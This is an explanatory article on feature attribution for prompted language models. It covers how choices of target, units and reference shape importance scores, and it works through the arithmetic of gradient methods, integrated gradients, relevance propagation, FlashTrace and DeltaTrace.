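# What feature attribution reveals about reasoning in prompted language models

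## What an importance score for a prompt measures

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining one output of a machine-learning model. These methods give each part of the input an importance score, a number that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. For a large language model, the input is a prompt, and its parts may be words, sentences or worked examples. Developers use the scores to find out why a model wrote a wrong word, or whether a demographic detail affected an answer when it shouldn't have. Computing the scores is mostly a matter of running software, but interpreting them is harder because the same method can give the same prompt different scores depending on a few choices that papers often leave unstated. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call a score reported without those choices "an underdetermined quantity."

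### From prompt to answer

A language model handles text as tokens: whole words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes one raw number, a logit, for every token in a vocabulary that usually runs to tens of thousands. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\ell(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\ell(b)}}$$

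where $\ell(a)$ is the logit of token $a$. The system picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

The probability of a longer response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens already written. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The result is a log-probability, measured in nats. Anyone who runs a model locally can read these numbers directly, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, but chatbot users generally can't.

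*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts prompting, where the text of the prompt alone specifies the task, with the older practice of retraining a model on labeled examples of each new task. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction or question, while a few-shot prompt also contains worked examples. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the answer.

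A small word problem will serve for the rest of this discussion:

> Mia has 3 boxes with 4 pens in each. She gives away 5 pens. How many pens does Mia have left?

A model might reply "7" straight away, or write "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7".

### Choosing the target

What did "in each" contribute to the answer? Nobody can say until they have fixed three things. The target is the output quantity to explain, such as the logit of "7". The units are the pieces of input that receive scores. The reference is the altered or empty input that serves as the comparison. With those in hand, the simplest possible score is a subtraction,

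$$s_i = F(x) - F(x_{-i})$$

where $F$ is the target, $x$ is the full prompt and $x_{-i}$ is the reference, here the prompt with unit $i$ taken out. Other methods estimate contributions from derivatives instead of deletions, but they need the same three choices.

The target matters more than one might expect, as a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens can show. The tokens are "7", "2" (the answer one gets by adding 3 and 4 instead of multiplying them) and "There" (the start of "There are 7 pens"). On the full prompt, their logits are 14, 12 and 11. Deleting the final question changes them to 11, 9 and 11. Deleting "in each" changes them to 12, 13 and 11. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same with real ones.

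| Part deleted | Score if the target is the logit of "7" | Score if the target is the log-probability of "7" | Score if the target is the logit of "7" minus the logit of "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final question | 3 | 0.59 | 0 |
| "in each" | 2 | 1.24 | 3 |

The final question is more important than "in each" when measured by the logit of "7", but less important when measured by the log-probability. The two measures disagree because deleting "in each" also raises the logit of the rival answer "2", which lowers the probability of "7" further without affecting its logit.

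Real models show the same effect. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran one attribution method on 120 factual questions, changing only the target and keeping the output token the same. The rankings of prompt tokens by logit and by log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 means identical order. The correlation between the log-probability and probability rankings was even lower, at 0.47, although one quantity is just the logarithm of the other. The test covered one method on one fairly small model, and the scores often didn't add up to the output change they were supposed to divide, so part of the reordering may be numerical error. However, the toy example shows that some reordering would remain without numerical error.

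Chains of thought complicate importance scores because, by the time the model computes the logit for the final "7", its own words "12 − 5 =" are part of the input, and they predict "7" very well. If those words are scored, they will take a large share of the total. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier words took 29% of the total score, against 25% for the user's question, and much of the rest went to formatting tokens with no content. Someone who saw such a map might conclude that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. One remedy is to leave the model's earlier words in place but give them no score. When Nguyen did this, roughly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

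That remedy has a weakness when applied to reasoning. With "12 − 5 =" held in place, the last token is nearly settled whatever the prompt contains, so the score misses the prompt's real influence, which is on the choice to write "3 × 4" in the first place. A target that covers the whole response captures that influence. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores a response, including its reasoning, and explains the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens. Its scores are signed, so a word can count for or against the response, and a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. However, a long response contains a lot of ordinary phrasing, so a high score may reflect influence on the wording as much as on the arithmetic.

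### Why this token and not that one

Asking why a model wrote "7" combines several questions: why it wrote a numeral, why a single digit, and why this digit. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed separating such questions by naming an alternative output. In their example, GPT-2 continues the input "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to give the highest score to "from", the last word of the input. This is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". The word "dog" stands out when the question is why the model wrote "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" stands out when the alternative is "walking".

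The target in a contrastive attribution is the difference

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{token produced}) - \ell(\text{named alternative})$$

and each unit's score is its contribution to that difference. With deletion, for instance, one subtracts the drop in the alternative's logit from the drop in the produced token's logit. (Yin and Neubig call the produced token the target and the alternative the foil.) The formula has a convenient reading. Both probabilities share the same softmax denominator, which cancels when one divides them, so $\Delta\ell$ is exactly the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. A difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means odds of $e$, about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 2 means about 7.4 to 1. These odds compare only the two named tokens. Both could be unlikely.

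In the pens example, contrasting "7" with "2" measures how much each part of the prompt favored multiplying over adding. In the toy table, "in each" gets all the credit. Contrasting "7" with "There" would measure how much each part favored starting the reply with a bare number, which has little to do with arithmetic.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, where a linguistic rule identifies the word that determines which sentence is correct. Contrastive scores identified that word better overall than non-contrastive scores, and the advantage tended to grow with the word's distance from the predicted token. Non-contrastive scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Accuracy was 61.4% with no explanation, 63.1% to 64.0%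 with non-contrastive scores and 64.6% to 65.6% with contrastive scores. The improvement was statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 itself was wrong, students with contrastive scores guessed correctly 52% of the time, barely above chance.

A contrastive score is also only as good as the alternative token it uses. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study failures on standard benchmarks. They look for the earliest token at which a response goes wrong, and accept an alternative only if substituting it puts the response back on a correct path. They also require a logit difference above 1, partly because lower numerical precision alone can shift logits by about 0.5. Between 17% and 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, had a pair of tokens that met these conditions, so most failures had no suitable pair to explain.

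### Units and references

The choice of units changes what an importance score measures. Scores for single tokens might separate "in" from "each", a distinction of little interest. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores whole sentences instead so that people can interpret the results. In a few-shot prompt, the natural unit is often the worked example, and in a chain of thought, it's the reasoning step. When several prompts vote on a dataset's labels, the unit can be a whole prompt.

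Some methods, including DeltaTrace, guarantee that a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Deletion does not guarantee this, because removing "4" and "pens" one at a time can have quite different effects from removing the whole first sentence. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat defining the units as part of the problem, and consider token scores and word scores incomparable unless the grouping is stated.

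The least visible choice is the reference, the input that the original prompt is compared with. Deleting the "5" from "She gives away 5 pens" leaves readable English, but the problem is now missing information. Replacing "5" with "4" tests more narrowly whether the output depends on this particular value. Replacing it with "five" should produce a score near zero if the model treats both the same way.

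Most research uses blanker substitutes:

- *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) swaps in the padding token, a filler that software uses to make texts equal in length.
- Liang and colleagues replace all the scored tokens at once with the token that normally marks the end of a text.
- Shilpika and colleagues put nothing specific in the gap. They average over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by how probable it is in that position given the rest of the prompt. The score is then the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the response with the real token known, over its probability with that token unknown.

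*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises a serious objection to the blank substitutes, which is that an ordinary left-to-right model never learned to read padding, or a vector of zeros, as an absence of information. The score therefore mixes the effect of losing the word with the model's reaction to a strange input. (The paper's own model avoids the problem because its training included a mask token.) The same objection seems to apply to a row of end-of-text tokens in the middle of a prompt. For a word problem, swapping one number for another probably gives the cleanest comparison, since the prompt stays a normal word problem. But then the score measures only the effect of the number's value, not the effect of having a number there at all.

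Some of these difficulties hardly arose for early attribution methods, because the models had only a handful of possible outputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, borrowed word saliency from computer vision. They took the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "negative review", with respect to each word's internal representation, and treated a large derivative as a sign of importance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains any classifier's prediction by fitting a simple, readable model to the classifier's behavior near one input. In 2017 Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a reference to the actual input, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit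 among players. These methods suited models with one fixed set of labels, but in a prompted model any token in the vocabulary can come next, the output is a sequence, and the model's own output becomes its input. Researchers have tried to define again what an importance score explains, using contrastive targets in 2022 and whole-response targets more recently. Zhao and colleagues also warned in 2023 that gradient and SHAP methods could require too much computation on models with billions of parameters.

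### What people want to know from the scores

People bring three different questions to a set of scores, and they are easy to run together.

The direct way to find out what would change the output is to edit the prompt and run the model again. In the toy example, deleting "in each" changes the lead of "7" over "2" from 2 to −1, so a system that always takes the top token would now write "2". The importance score alone doesn't show whether the output would change, because a unit with a contrastive score of 1.5 could be the most important in the prompt and still be too weak to overturn a lead of 2.

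A deletion score measures how much the output changes when part of the prompt is removed, which doesn't always show what information the model used. Suppose a problem mentions twice that there are 3 boxes. Deleting either mention may change almost nothing, because the other remains, so both would get low scores even though the answer depends on the number of boxes. A part of the prompt can also get a high score only because deleting it leaves the prompt garbled.

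The last is the mechanism, the internal steps that turned the prompt into the answer. A model could reach "7" by multiplying and subtracting, or by retrieving the answer to a nearly identical problem it saw in training. Either way, "3", "4" and "5" could receive high scores. According to Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on interpretability, attribution identifies what the model used but not how the model processed it. Shilpika and colleagues likewise say they do not explain the model's decision process. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a small model had written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is approximately 1.4 and had to produce the next digit. It preferred 0 to the correct digit, 1. It's hard to see what scores over the prompt could add here, since the model had every number it needed and the error lay in the calculation. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining the error may require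 tracing individual neurons.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A set of scores can look reasonable and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A heat map that highlights "3", "4", "in each" and "5" is plausible because a person would use those words to solve the problem. Whether it is faithful depends on how the model reached its answer, and the reader's own sense of how to solve the problem is not evidence either way.

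An explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it's wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who might rely on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

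An early experiment showed a mismatch between saliency scores and a network's behavior. Li and colleagues gave a simple neural network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The scores were high for the second clause and close to zero for "I hate the movie". But the network classified the full sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as clearly positive, so it must have relied on the clause with the low scores.

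Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings of explanations or human labels for the right evidence, because both measure agreement with what people expect. By that standard, Yin and Neubig's grammar result is evidence of plausibility, since it shows that contrastive scores identify the word a linguist would point to. Scores can instead be tested against the model's behavior, for example by deleting high-scoring units and checking whether the output changes as much as the scores imply. This tests behavioral faithfulness, which is a narrower property than fidelity to the reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, since an explanation simplifies the model, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task than whether it is faithful.

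They also identify an assumption behind most heat maps, that different parts of the input contribute independently. The pens problem violates this assumption even if the solution is treated as just the formula $3 \times 4 - 5$, with zero as the reference for each number. Setting 3 or 4 to zero lowers the result by 12, while setting 5 to zero raises it by 5. The three contributions are therefore 12, 12 and −5, which add up to 19, but the answer is 7. The game-theoretic rule behind SHAP splits the product evenly between 3 and 4, so the scores become 6, 6 and −5 and add up to 7. This is a sensible convention for sharing credit, but nothing in the formula corresponds to a 6, and someone who saw only the three scores could not tell that two of the numbers had been multiplied.

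## Scores from gradients and relevance propagation

Deleting parts of a prompt one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each part. Backpropagation, the procedure used to adjust a model's weights during training, needs only one forward and one backward pass for the whole prompt, whatever its length. The forward pass computes the output from the input. The backward pass starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying derivatives, until it has the derivative of the output with respect to every number in the input.

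The derivatives are taken with respect to embeddings, because a token such as "5" can't be changed by a small amount. A model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector usually with thousands of entries, and everything after that is ordinary arithmetic. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $F$ is the target, the gradient $g_i = \partial F / \partial e_i$ is a vector with as many entries as $e_i$. The simplest methods differ in how they reduce this vector to a single score.

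### Three ways to use a gradient

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector:

$$s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_{i,k}^2}$$

*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) uses this norm to get one number per token from gradient-based methods. A large value means a small change to the embedding could change the target a lot. The norm can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the target. It also measures only local sensitivity. Suppose one step in a network computes $h = \min(x, 1)$, and $x$ is 2. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises $h$ from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient norm gives $x$ no importance.

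Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the results:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot e_i = \sum_k g_{i,k}\, e_{i,k}$$

Gradient-times-input scores can be positive or negative. The formula extends the slope at the actual input in a straight line to an embedding of all zeros, which serves as an implicit reference. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as the gradient norm. If the model were linear and its output were zero at the zero input, the scores would add up exactly to the output.

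This fails even for simple multiplication. For $f(a,b) = ab$ at the point $(2,3)$, with reference $(0,0)$, the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $b$ and $a$, so the gradient is $(3,2)$. Gradient times input gives $(2 \times 3,\ 3 \times 2) = (6,6)$, which sums to 12, although $f$ is 6. As with $3 \times 4$ in the pens problem, the scores sum to twice the product, and with three factors they would sum to three times the product.

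Integrated gradients fixes the total by using slopes from the whole way between the reference and the input. For an input $x$ and a reference $x'$, the score of entry $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding entries. In the product example, the point at stage $\alpha$ is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 along the path, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives a score of 3. For $b$, the average derivative is 1 and the distance is 3, so the score is also 3. The two scores sum to 6. The method also handles $\min(x,1)$ correctly. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying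 by 2 gives the full change of 1.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and calls this property completeness, meaning that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) used 20 points. If each of the 20 slopes is taken at the far end of its interval, the product example gives 3.15 and 3.15 instead of 3 and 3, so the total is 5% too high. An error in the total is easy to check for on a real model, since computing the correct total takes only two forward passes.

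Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. With $(1,1)$ as the reference instead of $(0,0)$, the difference to explain is $6 - 1 = 5$, and integrated gradients assigns 2 to $a$ and 3 to $b$. The scores are no longer tied, although the function and the input are the same. The division also depends on the path. If the path from $(0,0)$ first raises $a$ to 2 and then raises $b$ to 3, the product stays at zero during the first step, so $a$ gets 0 and $b$ gets 6, which also sums correctly. Sarpong and Commey list both the reference and the path among the choices that define a score.

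For text, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest the zero embedding as the reference. The objection to blank substitutes then applies along the whole path, because a vector halfway between the embedding of "5" and zero doesn't correspond to any token either. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* still applies the method to tokens in a chain of thought to estimate their influence on the final answer.

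### Relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues argue that plain gradients are too noisy in deep models to be reliable. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also uses a backward pass, but it passes back relevance instead of gradients. It starts with relevance equal to the output, usually a logit, and divides it among the inputs of the last operation, then among the inputs of the operation before it, and so on back to the embeddings. The division follows a principle of conservation, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total.

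A layer that computes weighted sums divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution. If neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that two inputs contribute 8 and −2 to a neuron, for a total of 6, and that the neuron has relevance 3. The inputs then receive 4 and −1. For an activation function that acts on one number at a time, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives an even simpler rule, which passes the relevance on unchanged.

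Sarpong and Commey note that this version of LRP coincides with gradient times input on networks that have only weighted sums and simple rectifier activations, without constant terms. LRP can therefore improve on gradient times input only in networks with other operations. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has several. The most important is attention, which lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions. Attention compares a position's query vector with a key vector from each earlier position, giving one score per earlier position. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. Attention therefore multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the prompt. This is the same kind of product that made gradient times input count $ab$ twice.

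AttnLRP, the variant by Achtibat and colleagues, divides relevance in attention as follows. Suppose one position attends to two earlier tokens with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the tokens' values are the single numbers 5 and 10. The output is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 4 + 2 = 6$. Let its relevance also be 6.

1. The sum rule divides the 6 into 4 for the first token's term and 2 for the second's.
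2. Each term is a product, so the rule gives half to the weight and half to the value. The values receive 2 and 1, and the weights receive 2 and 1. Applied to $ab$, the same halving gives $(3,3)$. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this is the Shapley division when the reference is zero.
3. The relevance of the values continues back to the tokens that supplied them.
4. The relevance of the weights passes through softmax to the comparison scores, and from there to the queries and keys.

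The softmax step doesn't conserve total relevance. Its rule is $R_i = x_i\,(R'_i - p_i \sum_j R'_j)$, where $x_i$ is a comparison score, $p_i$ is the weight it produced and $R'_i$ is the relevance that arrived at that weight. For example, comparison scores of 1.39 and 0 produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If relevances of 2 and 1 arrive at those weights, the first score gets $1.39 \times (2 - 0.8 \times 3) \approx -0.55$ and the second gets 0, so the total changes from 3 to −0.55. The difference belongs to a constant term in the approximation, which the method doesn't pass on. Tan and colleagues, who use AttnLRP, also warn that it doesn't enforce conservation. A low score for the relevant words therefore doesn't imply a high score for irrelevant ones.

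Normalization layers, which rescale vectors to a standard size, also need a special rule. The usual linear approximation would send nearly all the relevance to a constant, so AttnLRP treats the rescaling factor as fixed and passes relevance straight through. *A Close Look* reports that early versions of LRP for transformers had no rule for the layers between attention blocks. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions ignore positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order, and so lose the relevance of a token's position. LRP's rules apply to individual operations, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores, which can't happen with exact integrated gradients.

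Relevance propagation takes little compute, because it needs only a single backward pass in which the derivative at each special operation is replaced with a modified one. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the result as the input multiplied by the modified gradient, so the code is almost the same as for gradient times input. The pass also gives every internal neuron a relevance score. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores on a small model that had completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and found a neuron that responds to text about cold temperatures. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store.

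### Why special tokens draw large scores

Most language models put a beginning-of-sequence token before the text, and chat models add tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. These tokens often receive the largest scores in the prompt. *ADAG* (2026) found that most of the attribution in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B went to the beginning-of-sequence token.

The likely cause is the attention sink, a pattern in which models learn to put spare attention on a few tokens with little content. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token gets more attention than any other in 98% of the attention heads (units that work in parallel in each layer) of LLaMA and other widely used models. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025)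 traces the mechanism to the first attention layer, which marks the first token as different from the rest. That token's internal vector then grows unusually large. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) shows that full stops, colons and line breaks can also act as sinks.

Relevance rules turn this attention into scores. In step 1 above, a token's share is its weight times its value, so a token with a very large weight gets a large share unless its value is tiny. But a large share doesn't necessarily mean that the model's output depends on the token's content. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed attention heads and measured the effect on a standard knowledge test. In deeper layers, removing the heads that attended most to the beginning-of-sequence token tended to hurt performance least.

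There is a stronger reason to distrust the first token's score. In a left-to-right model, the internal vectors at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. The first token has none before it, so its vectors are the same for every prompt and can't carry any information about boxes or pens. How strongly later tokens attend to it does vary, but that depends on those later tokens.

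The standard remedy is to leave special tokens out. *ADAG* excludes the beginning-of-sequence token from its input scores. Tan and colleagues exclude all special tokens and divide the remaining scores by the largest absolute value among them. Excluding tokens makes heat maps readable but hides their share of the total, which could be most of it. The argument about the first token doesn't apply to a marker or full stop in the middle of a prompt. Such a token's representation can contain information from everything before it, and the model may use it to store a summary of the preceding sentence. Deleting its score might then discard real influence of the prompt, so reporting the excluded share seems better than dropping it silently.

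### FlashTrace: following influence through generated tokens

The methods described so far explain one output token at a time. A reasoning model may write 5,000 tokens, and scoring each one separately takes thousands of backward passes, or many times more with integrated gradients. According to Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, integrated gradients takes more than 10 hours for one response of that length.

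They also observed the effect that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. On a retrieval problem that an 8-billion-parameter model could solve with or without written reasoning, the model's own reasoning received about 80% of the total score, and over 90% as it grew longer. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. This pilot used a single example, but its results are consistent with Nguyen's.

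FlashTrace, their method, measures contributions with vectors instead of derivatives. If $y$ is a vector inside the model and $z$ is the part of it that came from one source token, the score is

$$\mathrm{Prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. This is the amount by which $y$ would shrink without $z$. For $y = (4,-2)$ and $z = (3,1)$, the size falls from 6 to 4, so the score is 2. For $z = (-1,0)$, removing $z$ would make $y$ larger, and the score is 0. A source that worked against the result therefore looks the same as one that did nothing.

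To explain many tokens at once, FlashTrace adds up their vectors and scores the sum. Attention makes this cheap. Source token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a vector that doesn't depend on $i$. The contribution to a whole span is therefore

$$\sum_{i} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i} \alpha_{ij}$$

The program adds up the weights, which are single numbers, and does the slow vector calculation once per source token instead of once per pair. If a source token pushes two positions in opposite directions, its effects may cancel out in the sum. Pan and colleagues compared this shortcut with a version that traces every reasoning token individually, which took about 15 times as long and did only slightly better.

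The last ingredient is recursion. FlashTrace first scores everything that came before the answer, including the reasoning. It then makes the reasoning the new target, weighting each reasoning token by the score it just received, and scores everything again. With one such extra hop, an input token's final score is

$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}$$

where $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are its scores in the two rounds and $\rho_0$ is the share of the first round that went to the reasoning. Suppose that the input gets 10% of the first round and the reasoning gets 90%, and that the input gets 40% of the second round. The input's total is then $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.46$. The other 0.54 remains with the reasoning and would need more hops.

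It is unclear whether the recursion improves the ranking of input tokens. Pan and colleagues tested their scores by removing the top-ranked tokens and measuring how quickly the probability of the response fell. On multi-step questions, the results were almost identical with zero, one, two or three hops. Perhaps the hops mainly change how much of the total score reaches the input tokens, and affect their ranking much less.

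Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, argue that a few hops are not enough, at least for models that reason about images. They build a table $W$ of direct influences between all pairs of tokens and add up paths of every length, $\gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer paths. Because influence only runs forward through the text, the sum has finitely many terms and equals $(I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$, which can be computed directly. In one of their examples, the evidence was an officer's cap in a photograph. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches, following the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd. This is one favorable case, but it shows how evidence can reach an answer through many weak connections that a search for the strongest path would miss.

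### DeltaTrace: secant slopes in place of tangent slopes

FlashTrace estimates where the information in a response came from, which Pan and colleagues note isn't a direct measure of cause and effect. DeltaTrace starts from a measurable effect. Liang and colleagues run the model twice on the stored response, once after the original prompt and once with a filler token in place of all the scored words. The model's internal vectors at the response positions differ between the runs because the prompts differ. The difference in the log-probability of the response, $\Delta F$, is the total that DeltaTrace divides.

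An ordinary backward pass can't divide it correctly, because it uses tangent slopes, which describe only very small changes around the original run. DeltaTrace uses secant slopes, which join the values from the two runs:

$$\text{tangent: } f'(a_1) \qquad\qquad \text{secant: } \frac{f(a_1) - f(a_0)}{a_1 - a_0}$$

Here $a_1$ is the value in the original run and $a_0$ the value in the masked run. For example, $\min(x,1)$ increases by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2. Multiplying the secant slope of 0.5 by the change in $x$ gives this full increase, whereas using the tangent slope at 2 gives zero.

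In attention, both the weights and the values change between the original and masked runs. As before, the original run has weights 0.8 and 0.2, values 5 and 10, and output 6. If the masked run has weights 0.5 and 0.5 and values 1 and 2, its output is 1.5, and the rule has to account for a change of 4.5.

1. Write $P$ for the weights, $V$ for the values and $Y$ for the output, with subscript 0 for the masked run and $\Delta$ for original minus masked. Expanding the product gives $\Delta Y = P_0\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,V_0 + \Delta P\,\Delta V$. The last term exists only because both factors changed, and it belongs to neither of them alone.
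2. Split that term equally between the two factors. The formula becomes $\Delta Y = \bar P\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar V$, where the bars mean averages over the two runs.
3. Compute the part that comes from the values. The average weights are 0.65 and 0.35, and the values rose by 4 and 8, so this part is $2.6 + 2.8 = 5.4$.
4. Compute the part that comes from the weights. The average values are 3 and 6, and the weights changed by 0.3 and −0.3, so this part is $0.9 - 1.8 = -0.9$. It is negative because the original prompt moved attention toward the token with the smaller value.
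5. Add the parts: $5.4 - 0.9 = 4.5$, as required. Tangent slopes from the original run would have given 3.3.
6. Send the weights' part back through softmax. With $p_{0,i}$ and $p_{1,i}$ for the weight of token $i$ in the masked and original runs, the slope of each comparison score is $m_i = \ell_i\,(\bar V_i - c)$. The factor $\ell_i = (p_{1,i} - p_{0,i}) / (\ln p_{1,i} - \ln p_{0,i})$ is a kind of average of the two weights, and $c$ is the average of the $\bar V_i$ weighted by $\ell_i$. Subtracting $c$ reflects the competition in softmax, where more weight for one token means less for the others.
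7. Divide the result between queries and keys with the same averaging rule as in step 2, and continue to the embeddings.

In the example, the slopes in step 6 are about −0.65 and 0.65. If masking changed only the first comparison score, from 1.39 to 0, its contribution is $1.39 \times (-0.65) \approx -0.9$, the amount that step 4 assigned to the weights. Nothing is lost, whereas the AttnLRP rule lost most of the relevance at this point. (Step 6 takes the output $Y$ itself as the target. In a full model, the slopes arriving from later layers multiply these numbers.)

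At the end, a token's score is its effective slope times the change in its embedding, summed over the embedding's entries. The scores of all tokens add up to $\Delta F$. A token that is the same in both runs has the same embedding, so its score is exactly zero. The beginning-of-sequence token therefore needs no separate exclusion step, provided that the analyst doesn't mask it.

The exact total can make the individual scores seem more precise than they are. For the product $ab = 6$ with reference $(0,0)$, DeltaTrace gives $(3,3)$, like integrated gradients, but masking $a$ alone would lower the result by 6. The total measures the effect of masking all the scored tokens together. Each token's score is its share of that effect under the equal-split convention, and doesn't predict the effect of masking that token alone.

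### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Passes through the model | Signed? | Reference | Scores sum to a measured difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | No | None | No |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Yes | Zero embedding, implied | Only if the model is linear |
| Integrated gradients | About 20 forward, 20 backward | Yes | Explicit | Yes, apart from numerical error |
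| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | Yes | Implied by the rules | No |
| FlashTrace | 1 forward, then 1 scoring pass per round | No | None | No |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 modified backward | Yes | Explicit | Yes |

All six methods need the model's weights and internal values, so an analyst who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot can't use them. New architectures may also need new rules. Liang and colleagues, for example, had to derive one for models that replace some attention layers with a running memory.

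Memory is often the tighter limit for those who do have the weights. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and these grow with the length of the text. In Pan and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients ran out of memory on most of the samples, on a machine with 400 GB of graphics memory. AttnLRP can store only some of the intermediate results and recompute the rest, which requires a second forward pass. FlashTrace needs the attention weights of every layer, and the memory they take up grows with the square of the text's length unless the program recomputes them in blocks. It handled a 5,000-token response in under 20 seconds, against more than 38 minutes for the fastest earlier method in the comparison. DeltaTrace's additional memory grows only in proportion to length. On 16 shorter examples, it took about as long as FlashTrace with one hop (11.4 seconds against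 12.2 in total) and used less memory at its peak (18.8 GB against 21.5 GB).

Unsigned scores are adequate for finding the passage that a long answer drew on. They are less suited to debugging a wrong answer, where the important word may be one that supported the right answer but was outweighed by others. If a model wrote "2" for the pens problem, a contrastive attribution ought to give "in each" a negative score. The gradient norm can't be negative, and FlashTrace would give the phrase either a positive score or zero.

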